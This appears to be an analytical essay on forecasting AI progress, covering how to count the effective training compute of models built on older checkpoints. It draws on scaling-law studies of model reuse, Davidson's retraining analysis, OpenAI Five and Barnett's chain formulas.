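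Applying today's multiplier to all the compute is right if the developer abandons the old base and uses all 1.1e26 FLOP in a fresh run with current methods. The new model then has 3.3e26 effective FLOP, none of it inherited. The rule is also right for improvements that work on a finished model. If better prompting and tools make any model as capable as one with three times the training compute, they improve the old base as much as the new stage.

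Real progress mixes improvements that help any model with improvements that help only new training. Suppose the threefold gain consists of a factor of 2 from better tools, which are the first kind, and a factor of 1.5 from better training methods, which are the second. If the two factors multiply, the base's 1e26 FLOP counts as 2e26 effective FLOP and the RL stage's 1e25 counts as 3e25, for a total of 2.3e26. To choose the right rule, a forecaster has to know which improvements produced the multiplier as well as its size.

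The one-run formula is correct for a fresh run, but it can easily undercount or overcount effective compute for a model built on an older checkpoint. Entering only the latest stage gives 3 × 1e25, or 3e25 effective FLOP, which is less than a quarter of the stage-by-stage total. Entering the lineage compute gives 3.3e26, which is too high. The formula uses the multiplier for a single date, but the model's training stages have different dates.

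A forecaster can also count post-training twice. Davidson treats every form of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute per physical FLOP, so a useful new RL stage can appear as a higher multiplier. In the earlier example, the RL stage improves the model as much as making the pretraining run five times larger would have, so the model is worth 5e26 effective FLOP. A forecaster can record this as a multiplier of about 4.5 on the lineage compute of 1.1e26, or leave the base at 1e26 and give the RL stage a multiplier of 40, because its 1e25 FLOP added the equivalent of 4e26. Both methods give the same total. Applying the 4.5 multiplier to the base and then adding the RL stage at 40 would count the same improvement twice.

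### Retraining when software improves quickly

The two rules differ most when algorithms improve quickly, because new training soon becomes worth much more per FLOP than old training. Davidson examined an extreme case in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI can do all of AI research, it might improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. But developers currently need about three months to train a leading model, and every new generation might take that long.

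How much this matters depends on what developers have to do to use an improvement. Some gains need no retraining, such as better prompting, better use of tools, cheaper ways of running a model and perhaps fine-tuning. With continual training, developers keep adding to one model, so better methods make only later training more effective. A model retrained from scratch benefits fully from the latest methods but inherits nothing from earlier training. Davidson's theoretical analysis deals with retraining from scratch, while his spreadsheets compare continual training with gains that need no retraining. He mentions that Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet with retraining from scratch, but doesn't give its results.

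The theoretical analysis starts from the number of times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. Davidson estimates this number at roughly five without retraining, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then divides the development cycle into two steps, improving the software and retraining the AI. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers have to halve the time each step takes.

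Five software doublings halve the time needed to improve the software. To halve the training time too, developers use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Adding up the doubling times gives nearly the same answer. If the pace doubles after every five doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/5), or about 87%, as long as the one before, and the infinite series sums to 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. If retraining raises the number from five to six, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before and the sum is 9.2, which is 19% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most. In a very aggressive scenario where the pace doubles after every single doubling, retraining raises the number from one to two and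 makes the whole process about 70% longer.

Davidson assumes that developers alternate between improving algorithms and training models, although in practice they can do both at once. He also assumes that they can run enough of the training in parallel to finish it faster. If they can't, he thinks retraining could slow the intelligence explosion much more.

The spreadsheet with continual training begins just after developers have trained an AGI with 1e29 FLOP over 100 days. Algorithmic efficiency is then doubling every month, about ten times as fast as today. Developers now use half of their training compute to find better algorithms and half to keep training the same model. The spreadsheet weights each new training FLOP by algorithmic efficiency on the day it is used, so a FLOP used at the start adds 1 effective FLOP and a FLOP used 60 days later adds 4.

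By day 60 the model's total has risen only from 1e29 to 1.6e29 effective FLOP. Half of the compute for 60 days adds 3e28 physical FLOP, bringing the lineage compute to 1.3e29. Applying the day-60 multiplier of 4 to all of the lineage compute would give 5.2e29, more than three times the spreadsheet's 1.6e29.

The table in Forethought's note shows 1.3e30 effective FLOP at day 200, 13 times the starting value. The text gives a 100-fold increase for the same date, which contradicts the table. In the table, each FLOP of training between day 100 and day 200 added about 21 effective FLOP on average, so the figure of 100 may be the efficiency reached at the end of that period rather than the growth of the total.

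Davidson compares the spreadsheets by how long software takes to become infinitely good. Software gets there in finite time in the model because the model has no ceiling, whereas real progress would run into some limit. The first column of the table below is the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress.

| Software doublings | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day initial run | Months with a 30-day initial run |
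|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the initial run lasted 100 days and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Both slowdowns are far larger than the 20% from the theoretical analysis. Davidson attributes the gap to the length of training runs at the start. In the theoretical analysis, developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time software improves ten times as fast as today. In the main spreadsheet, software is already improving that fast at the start, but the last run took 100 days.

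That run is a large block of inherited compute, so further training takes a long time to outweigh it. Further training outweighs a 30-day run sooner, because the run is equivalent to fewer days of further training. Davidson considers the spreadsheet more realistic if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have shortened their runs, and the theoretical analysis more realistic if automation is gradual.

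Some of the slowdown probably comes from how he divides the compute. Retraining cuts research's share from all of the compute to half, and by his description this alone lengthens the first doubling of cumulative research from about 30 days to 60. A developer could divide it differently, for example by concentrating on research at first and training later with much better methods.

Davidson and Houlden later added retraining to a simulation with a wide range of possible parameters, by raising the number of doublings from N to N + 1. The results barely changed. The probability that an explosion would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and for ten years of progress it was 19% and 17%. The probabilities rose slightly because progress slows over time in many of their simulations, and by the same reasoning retraining makes that slowdown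 more gradual.

Their result is only weak evidence that retraining matters little, because they took the N + 1 rule from Davidson's theoretical analysis and didn't test it. Their estimate of the initial speed of progress also already included training time, so the comparison shows only how retraining affects the acceleration after that.

Davidson thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs take three months, unless there are large gains from running models more efficiently and from other post-training enhancements. His spreadsheet with continual training leaves these gains out. They would improve a finished model, however old its base, without developers having to wait for another training run.

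## How much an old checkpoint saves in a new run

GATE counts all the compute used to train an old model, while Davidson's one-run formula leaves it out unless the forecaster adds it by hand. Experiments on small models suggest that the right share to count depends on how the developer uses the checkpoint. It is probably close to 100% if the developer keeps training the same network on the same kind of data, but it can fall to zero if the developer enlarges the network and then trains it for a long time.

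### Comparing runs at equal loss

To measure reuse efficiency, researchers train one model from a checkpoint and another from random weights, and find how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. Then

reuse efficiency = (compute of the fresh run − new compute) / compute behind the checkpoint

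In the running example, the checkpoint took 1e26 FLOP to train and the new stage took 1e25. If a fresh run needed 8e25 FLOP to reach the same loss, the checkpoint saved 7e25, so its reuse efficiency is 70% (7e25 / 1e26). If the fresh run needed only 1e25, the checkpoint saved nothing. If it needed less than that, the efficiency is negative, and the developer would have done better to start from scratch.

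The idea of comparing runs at equal loss comes from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which measured the saving in data rather than compute. The paper compared models trained only on Python code with models trained on English text first, and estimated how much extra Python the Python-only models would have needed to reach the same loss. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text was worth about 300 million characters of Python, or 1,000 times the Python data it had. The text dataset was about 80 times larger than those 300 million characters.

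Pretraining hurt performance when Python data was plentiful. Small pretrained models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because the pretrained weights seemed too rigid to adapt. Their compute comparison excludes the compute used for pretraining, so it doesn't give the reuse efficiency.

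### A formula for two stages of training

In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) varied the amounts of both old and new training. They pretrained base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and reused them in two ways. In continued pretraining, they kept the network as it was and trained it on code or mathematics. In model growth, they enlarged the network by stacking copies of its layers or widening each layer, then trained it on more web text. For each variant, they combined five amounts of base training with five amounts of new training. They also ran further experiments across model sizes, for a total of over 450 runs.

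They found that one formula fits all the variants:

L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 × log D1) + E

D1 is the number of tokens the base model trained on, and D2 is the number of tokens in the new stage.

- L is the loss after the new stage, on held-out text of the kind used in that stage.
- E is the loss that would remain however much data the model trained on.
- A sets the overall scale of the part that training can remove.
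- D1^(−α1) is the head start. It shrinks as D1 grows, so a longer-trained base begins the new stage with a lower loss.
- D2^(−α2) is the ordinary gain from new training. The larger α2 is, the faster the loss falls.
- α3 × log D1 works against that gain. It brings the exponent on D2 closer to zero, so the loss falls more slowly if the base trained for longer.

For stacking, the fitted values of α2 and α3 are 0.119 and 0.003, so the exponent on D2 is about −0.050 for a base trained on 10 billion tokens and −0.043 for one trained on 100 billion. Ten times as much new data would cut the part of the loss that depends on data by about 11% with the first base and 9% with the second. These figures are rough because the published α3 has only one significant digit.

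Liew and Kato suspect that long training tunes the weights so finely to the old task that they become hard to change. They found that base models trained for longer had larger gradients in the new stage, meaning small changes to the weights affected the loss more. Other possible signs, such as the size of the weights, showed no clear trend, so the explanation is still tentative.

The strength of the slowdown depends on the method. Removing the α3 term from the formula raised its prediction error by about a third for continued pretraining on code and nearly tripled it for stacking. Forecasters can therefore treat the slowdown as well supported for enlarged models, at least at this scale, and as fairly mild for models that keep their size.

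They also tried a formula that simply adds the tokens of the two stages together:

L = A × (D1 + D2)^(−α) + E

This is the closest thing in the study to GATE's running total, because it counts an old token exactly as much as a new one. Liew and Kato expect it to hold if the network and the data stay the same. Its errors were roughly 9 to 14 times as large as those of their own formula when training switched to code or mathematics, or when the network was enlarged. Adding up lineage compute is therefore a fair approximation for a long run with pauses, but a poor one when developers keep changing the data or the architecture.

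Matthew Barnett had proposed another formula in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), which includes a "transfer gap", the most that pretraining could contribute even with unlimited pretraining data. The formula has no term that makes new training slower after a longer pretraining run, and its error for stacking was also nearly three times as large. The transfer gap is still useful to forecasters because it means a developer can't always make up for a lack of relevant data by using a bigger base.

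### When a fresh run overtakes

Liew and Kato compared a model they had enlarged from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. With little new data, the enlarged model was better whatever base they used. With more data, the model trained from scratch caught up and then pulled ahead, because its loss falls faster as data increases. Its fitted exponent on web text is about −0.092, which means that ten times as much data removes about 19% of the part of the loss that depends on data, compared with 9% to 11% for the enlarged model.

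This comparison trains both models on the same number of new tokens and excludes the compute used to train the base. Where the curves meet, the fresh run matches the enlarged model with the same new compute, so the reuse efficiency is zero at that point and negative after it.

Extrapolating to a base with 100 billion parameters, they estimate that the curves meet at about 13 trillion tokens if the base and the enlarged model each train on that many. By their estimate, a developer who did this would end up no better off than one who skipped the base and trained the larger model on 13 trillion tokens. But their largest model had 1 billion parameters, so the estimate depends on the formula holding over a hundredfold increase in size, which nobody has checked.

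The formula also implies that, given enough new data, a base with less training should produce a better model than a base with more. Setting the losses for two bases equal gives log D2 = α1/α3, so the loss curves for all bases should cross at the same amount of new data. With the rounded coefficients for stacking, this is about 4 trillion tokens, but the rounding of α3 alone allows anything from about 60 billion to more than 1,000 trillion.

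To look for this crossover, Liew and Kato trained some enlarged models for much longer. Their smallest models, enlarged from 15 to 30 million parameters, ended up so close together that random variation between runs hid any difference. The losses of the models enlarged from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters were easier to tell apart:

| New tokens | Base trained on 9 billion tokens | Base trained on 37 billion | Base trained on 74 billion | Gap between shortest and longest |
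|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 billion | 2.1997 | 2.1955 | 2.1913 | 0.0083 |
| 185 billion | 2.1823 | 2.1792 | 2.1764 | 0.0060 |
| 221 billion | 2.1780 | 2.1753 | 2.1728 | 0.0052 |
| 258 billion | 2.1659 | 2.1637 | 2.1616 | 0.0043 |

The longest-trained base is ahead in every row, but its lead has halved, which is what one would expect if the benefit of old training fades with more new training.

These losses also give a rough estimate of how much compute the extra base training saved. By interpolation, the model with the longest-trained base reached a loss of 2.1659 about 14 billion tokens before the model with the shortest-trained base. The extra training was about 65 billion tokens in a network half the size, which takes as much compute as 32 billion tokens in the enlarged network. So by the end of training, the extra base training had saved a bit under half as much compute as it used. Given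 the random variation that Liew and Kato report, the fraction could be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

That is consistent with a reuse efficiency of zero for the base as a whole, because enlarged models with longer-trained bases can be slightly better than other enlarged models even when a model trained from scratch beats them all.

Inherited compute looks much more useful in continued pretraining on code. The exponent is about −0.10 after pretraining on 10 billion tokens, compared with −0.113 for a model trained on code from scratch. The model trained from scratch gains on the other so slowly that the rounded coefficients don't show when, or whether, it would catch up.

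The experiments measure loss and don't directly measure what a system can do, which is what forecasters want to know. The formula also fails at extreme values. Once a base model has trained on more than about 1e17 tokens, the exponent changes sign, which would imply that further training makes the model worse. Liew and Kato expect the formula to fail well before that.

### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

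The same group had already found the slowdown in upcycling, a more drastic kind of reuse that turns an ordinary, or dense, model into a mixture-of-experts model. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. To upcycle a dense model, developers copy each layer's block into all of that layer's experts and then train the new model further.

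Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, fitted the same formula to upcycled models. They attribute the slowdown to the experts all starting as identical copies. If the dense model trained for a long time, each copy is already close to the best a single block can do, and the copies have trouble specialising.

Liew and colleagues were partly trying to reconcile two earlier results. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found in 2022 that upcycling keeps its advantage over a fresh run until the extra training reaches 120% of what went into the dense model. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2024 that a fresh run caught up at less than 100%. Liew and colleagues conclude that both can be right, because the catch-up point depends on how large the model is and how long the dense version trained.

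The estimated break-even point for an eight-expert model built from a dense model with 1 billion parameters is only about 4 billion tokens in each stage, compared with 13 trillion for stacking with a much larger model. In both of the studies behind these figures, the break-even point falls as models get larger, so the gap would probably be even wider between models of the same size. It would therefore be a mistake to apply one reuse efficiency from the literature to every kind of reuse.

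Liew and colleagues also considered a developer who has no dense model yet. For a fixed total budget, training the final model directly always worked better than training a dense model and then upcycling it. Upcycling therefore only makes sense if somebody has already trained the dense model, and the lineage compute of an upcycled model is more than a developer would need to reach the same loss from scratch, even with the same methods.

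### Reinforcement learning on top of a base

The new training stages discussed so far all used next-token prediction, but recent models also get a lot of new compute from RL. Starting RL without pretraining is hardly an option, because a language model with random weights almost never produces a correct answer, which leaves almost nothing to reward. The practical questions are how much pretraining RL needs and whether more pretraining makes it work better.

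The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, in which Shen, Li and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. For a given amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher (rank correlation 0.93 to 0.99). Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute (correlation 0.84). The team found the same pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

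A longer-trained base improved faster here but slower in Liew and Kato's study, possibly because the two studies measured different things. The chess team measured the share of puzzles a model solves at the first attempt, and Liew and Kato measured loss. A long-trained model may have little left to gain in predicting text but still have much to gain in reliability, if it already finds the right move some of the time. The chess results fit this reading. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred, and for the larger models it hardly changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. The chess team also fitted only the part of each run before scores levelled off, and cautions that the trend may not hold outside that range.

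If the pattern holds for large models, nobody can divide a finished model's ability into a share from the base and a share from RL, because each makes the other more valuable. How a developer divides the compute also matters. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A developer with a small budget therefore gains more from a better base, but the benefit of RL increases with the budget.

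How much pretraining a model needs before RL works depends on the task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started RL from early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, RL could work after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, although some runs did not improve until the checkpoints reached about 10 billion. For problems this easy, most of the compute in a much longer pretraining run would be unnecessary. This is probably not true of the long, difficult tasks that matter for timeline models.

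An extra training stage between pretraining and RL can help too. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the same total compute, this stage followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with an extra stage solved about two percentage points more of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and kept that lead through the first 20 steps of RL. That experiment used a single run of each model and was too short to show whether starting from the better model made RL more effective.

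*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that some models adapted worse after longer pretraining, and its theoretical analysis suggests the damage is greatest when the new task is very different from the old one. The paper covers fine-tuning, not RL, but it is another reason to doubt that more inherited compute always helps.

Most other work on RL scaling doesn't vary the length of pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits curves for a fixed base model, so the curves can't show how much the base model contributed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that larger ones learn more efficiently, but this may be due to their size as much as their pretraining compute.

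### OpenAI Five and Rerun

In all of these comparisons, the researchers use much the same methods for the old training as for the new. Methods improve over a real project, so a series of training runs that each build on the last can take far more compute than a rebuild from scratch. The clearest example is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. It learned by RL, playing mostly against itself, without pretraining on human games.

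*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team kept one agent in training for ten months while changing its network, the information it received and its rewards. During that time, the game's publisher also released new versions with different rules. After a change, the old weights often no longer fitted the new network, so the team developed techniques, which they called surgery, to convert them into weights for the new network that played equally well. They performed more than twenty surgeries, including one that let them move to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions.

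After the match, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final versions of the game, the network and the training code. OpenAI Five had taken 770 petaflop/s-days (about 6.7e22 FLOP), while Rerun took 150 (about 1.3e22). Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

About 20% of the original compute was more than enough to rebuild the agent. OpenAI Five had a lineage compute of 770 petaflop/s-days, but its from-scratch equivalent with the final methods was less than 150. If a forecaster had used the lineage compute as the requirement for a champion Dota agent, the estimate would have been more than five times too high for anyone who had the final code.

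Part of the difference is that OpenAI Five spent months learning under rules and settings that the team later replaced. But the old weights may also have held it back. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. This resembles the slowdown in language models, though a single pair of runs can't establish the cause.

Surgery was still the right choice at the time. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, although they would probably have made fewer changes. Twenty restarts at 150 petaflop/s-days each would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly four times what OpenAI Five used.

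The team also could not have started with Rerun, which needed so little compute because it used an environment, a network design and training settings that the team had worked out over the previous ten months, largely by experimenting on OpenAI Five. Getting to Rerun therefore took at least 920 petaflop/s-days, the sum of the two runs, not counting smaller experiments. A developer with 150 petaflop/s-days in June 2018 but none of those lessons would probably have trained something like an early, much weaker OpenAI Five.

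## When a chain of past runs adds up and when growth outruns it

OpenAI Five kept its trained weights through ten months of changes. A forecaster looking a decade ahead has to consider a longer chain, in which each year's model builds on the last and inherits something from all the earlier ones. Matthew Barnett's 2023 report for Epoch AI is the most direct treatment of this case. He concluded that reuse adds little, because training budgets grow so fast that the latest run uses more compute than all the earlier ones combined. This reasoning applies when each run is larger than the last, but not when a large base model is followed by a smaller RL stage.

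### The sum of all earlier runs

Suppose a developer trains one model a year, every run uses r times as much compute as the one before, and each model keeps the full value of its predecessor. If the latest run uses C, the earlier ones used C/r, C/r² and so on. Over many years, the total approaches

C × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …) = C × r/(r − 1)

If runs double in size each year, the whole chain is worth twice the latest run. If they grow tenfold, it is worth only 1.11 times the latest run. Barnett worked out this multiple for four growth rates from Epoch AI's 2022 data:

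| What grows | Growth per year | Whole chain divided by latest run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 1.3 |
| Training compute and software | 10.5x | 1.1 |
| Hardware and software, with constant spending | 3.3x | 1.4 |
| Hardware alone, with constant spending | 1.3x | 4.1 |

The formula gives 4.3 for the last row, which differs from Barnett's figure, presumably because he rounded the growth rate only when he printed it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites an Epoch AI estimate that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. That is 1.325-fold growth a year, for which the formula gives 4.1.

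The rows that include software assume that better algorithms help only new training. If an improvement helps old weights just as much, it cancels out, and the ratio depends only on the growth of physical compute.

Barnett uses a lower growth rate for training compute in the text of his report: 130% a year, or 2.3-fold instead of 4.2-fold. He may have read a continuous growth rate as a yearly percentage, since a continuous rate of 1.3 is about 3.7-fold a year. The discrepancy hardly affects his conclusion, because any growth above threefold a year keeps the multiple below 1.5.

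### Losses along the chain

Barnett then allows for losses. His first case is kickstarting, which is distillation from an old model early in training. The same algebra works for inherited weights that lose some of their value. His equation is

A_n = C_n + α × A_(n−1)

C_n is the new compute used to train the nth model, A_n is the compute needed to match that model from scratch, and α is the reuse efficiency. In the experiments that introduced kickstarting, a student model sometimes reached a baseline level of performance in 10% of the usual training steps. If all steps take the same compute, that corresponds to an α of about 0.9.

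Barnett plots the results for various settings without giving a formula for the long run, but one follows by arithmetic. Let a_n be A_n/C_n, the multiple that reuse adds. Dividing the equation by C_n gives

a_n = 1 + (α/r) × a_(n−1)

When the multiple stops changing, a = 1 + (α/r) × a, so

a = r/(r − α)

At 4.2-fold growth, the multiple is 1.31 with no losses, 1.27 if α is 0.9 and 1.14 if α is 0.5. Losses matter much more when growth is slow. If hardware improves 1.325-fold a year and nothing else grows, the multiple is 4.1 with no losses and 1.6 if α is 0.5.

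When growth is fast, most of the benefit also comes from the most recent ancestor. At 4.2-fold growth with no losses, the second model in the chain has a multiple of 1.24, and later models approach 1.31. A forecaster would therefore lose little accuracy by ignoring everything more than two models back.

Barnett keeps α constant but warns that it may depend on scale. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports 10.6% higher accuracy from enlarging checkpoints than from training from scratch with the same extra compute. Liew and Kato found that the benefit shrinks as base models get larger and train for longer. If α falls along the chain, the multiple moves towards 1, which strengthens Barnett's conclusion.

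### Old weights and new algorithms

His other case is the reuse of the weights themselves, which may keep a developer from using the newest architecture. Barnett assumes that old training keeps its full value but that the developer gets only a share β of the current efficiency multiplier, P_n:

A_n = β × P_n × C_n + A_(n−1)

A fresh run would get P_n × C_n. To compare the two, let R be the yearly growth of effective compute and x_n the reused model's from-scratch equivalent divided by the fresh run's. By the same arithmetic as before,

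x_n = β + x_(n−1)/R

which settles at β × R/(R − 1). Reuse beats a fresh start only if this exceeds 1, so β has to be greater than 1 − 1/R. At 10.5-fold growth, the threshold is about 0.90.

The threshold is this high because the old model's compute is worth only about a tenth of the new run, while the loss of algorithmic efficiency applies to the entire new run. Even with β at 1, reuse is worth only 10.5% more than a fresh start, and with β at 0.8 it is worth 12% less.

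Barnett writes that the disadvantage compounds, so that reused models could fall further and further behind, but in the equation as printed the ratio settles at a constant. The disadvantage would compound under a different rule, in which the developer captures only a share of each year's software improvement and builds the next year's on that. Suppose software improves 2.5-fold a year, compute grows 4.2-fold, and a developer who keeps the old weights captures 90% of each year's software gain. That developer's software multiplier then grows 2.35-fold a year. The first reused model is 4% ahead of a fresh run, the second is 2% behind, and the fourth is 13% behind.

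This rule seems closer to what happens as an architecture ages, and it fits Barnett's expectation that developers would reuse weights for a few rounds at most. The choice of rule matters for forecasts because a constant discount lowers effective compute once, while a compounding discount lowers its growth rate.

### Newer growth rates and a slowdown

Growth has been even faster than Barnett assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's post on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Together they imply that effective compute grows 50-fold a year. The chain's multiple is 1.25 for compute alone and 1.02 with software included, in which case β has to exceed 0.98. At the low end of the software interval, effective compute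 grows tenfold a year, which gives roughly Barnett's figures, a multiple of 1.11 and a β threshold of 0.90.

However, the fivefold trend covers several years, and Epoch AI says in the same post that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If runs stopped growing, Barnett's sum would grow without limit. Ten equal runs with no losses would add up to ten times the latest one.

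Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of that stock, but not indefinitely. The post also argues that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result, because developers need new data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories. Spending has not slowed much so far. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

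The effect of a slowdown on the chain depends on whether software progress slows too. Barnett treats the two as independent. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that compute limits the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of compute, both measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that efficiency currently grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

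The table below applies both assumptions to a chain with no losses. Its figures are calculated from the long-run formula. In the last row, spending stays constant and only chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year according to Epoch AI.

| Growth in training compute | Compute alone | Software still improves 3.5x a year | Software slows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2.2x | 1.83 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
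| 1.49x | 3.04 | 1.24 | 1.97 |

So Barnett's assumption of independence makes little difference while compute grows quickly. With constant spending, dropping the assumption raises the benefit of reuse from 24% to nearly 100%, although it would take a chain of several runs to reach that level.

There is little evidence that software progress would slow this much. Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the length of tasks a language model can complete rises fairly steadily with training compute. That supports their assumption about how compute helps when algorithms are fixed, but it doesn't test whether compute limits the discovery of new algorithms. When they add human researchers to their model, halving compute growth slows the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

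Barnett's worry about independence was that reuse makes models better, and better models could speed up AI research. Reuse could also free compute for experiments, though this effect is probably tiny. At fivefold growth, a chain with no losses saves a developer about 20% of the new compute needed for the same performance. Whitfill and colleagues put training at about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so the saving is about 2% of the total. If reuse does speed up research noticeably, it will be because the models do more of the research, as in Davidson's simulations.

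### Continue the old run or start later

All these multiples assume one run a year, but the advantage of reuse depends on how long runs last. If a developer trains a new model every three months while compute grows fivefold a year, each run is only 1.5 times as large as the one before, and a chain with no losses adds up to three times the compute of the latest run instead of 1.25 times.

Sevilla and colleagues approached run length as a choice between starting now and waiting. A developer wants the most compute by a fixed deadline and can start at any time before it. An earlier start gives the run more time, while a later one lets the developer buy better chips. If chips improve at a continuous rate g, a short delay d raises the run's speed by a fraction g × d and costs it a fraction d/L of its length L. The two balance when

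L = 1/g

For chips alone, g is about 0.28 a year, so no run should last longer than about 3.6 years. Any longer run would lose to one that started later. Better algorithms and growing budgets add further reasons to wait:

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
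| Hardware, software and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

If developers followed the rule with all three improving, each run would have e (about 2.7) times the effective compute of the one before. By Barnett's formula, a chain with no losses would be worth 1.58 times its latest run, whatever the growth rate. Faster growth makes old compute lose value more quickly, but it also shortens the runs, so the two effects cancel.

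The argument leaves open whether a developer can upgrade a run that has already started. Sevilla and colleagues accept that a run can resume from a checkpoint on better hardware, but they assume that its algorithms stay roughly fixed from the start, which keeps the limit in the last row short. If a developer could apply every new algorithm as soon as it appeared, their equations would give a limit of about two years (calculated here from their growth rates). Barnett's β involves the same issue. The better new methods work on old weights, the longer it makes sense to keep training those weights.

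Epoch AI later updated the limit to about 9 months, with a 90% interval from 6 to 14, assuming that software improves threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster. With more recent estimates of tenfold software progress and 1.49-fold hardware progress a year, the formula gives 4.4 months. That is probably too short, because Epoch AI attributes much of the software progress to better data, which developers can introduce late in a run.

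*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post from a mentorship programme that Epoch AI ran with Harvard students in 2023, compared the argument with 95 training runs. The longest lasted 4,320 hours (six months), which was within every version of the limit except the shortest. But developers didn't seem to be making the trade-off the argument describes. Their chips were on average 2.5 years out of date, and within a given year, longer runs generally didn't use worse chips than shorter ones. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months usually gains nothing.

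In a reply to the post, a researcher at Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold. That seems reasonable, since an upper limit can be right even if nobody consciously applies it. The data on old chips mainly concern hardware, but for inherited compute the important question is how well new algorithms can be added to a model already in training. The post's only evidence on this is remarks from members of EleutherAI, an open research group, who said that developers sometimes switch methods during training.

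The six-month record is itself a case of reuse. The run is almost certainly OpenAI Five's, since the post dates it to 2019 and its 4,320 hours equal the 180 days of training that Berner and colleagues report for that system.

### When the latest stage is smaller than the base

Barnett's formula requires each run to be larger than the last. In the running example, a base model trained with 1e26 FLOP precedes an RL stage of 1e25, so r is 0.1 and r/(r − 1) is a meaningless negative number. Applying his equation for losses directly to the two stages gives

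A/C = (1e25 + α × 1e26) / 1e25 = 1 + 10α

If the base model used ten times as much compute as the new training stage and keeps its full value, the resulting model counts as having 11 times the new compute. At a reuse efficiency of 70% the multiple is 8, and at 10% it is 2. If the new stage is instead ten times the size of the base, full reuse adds only 10%.

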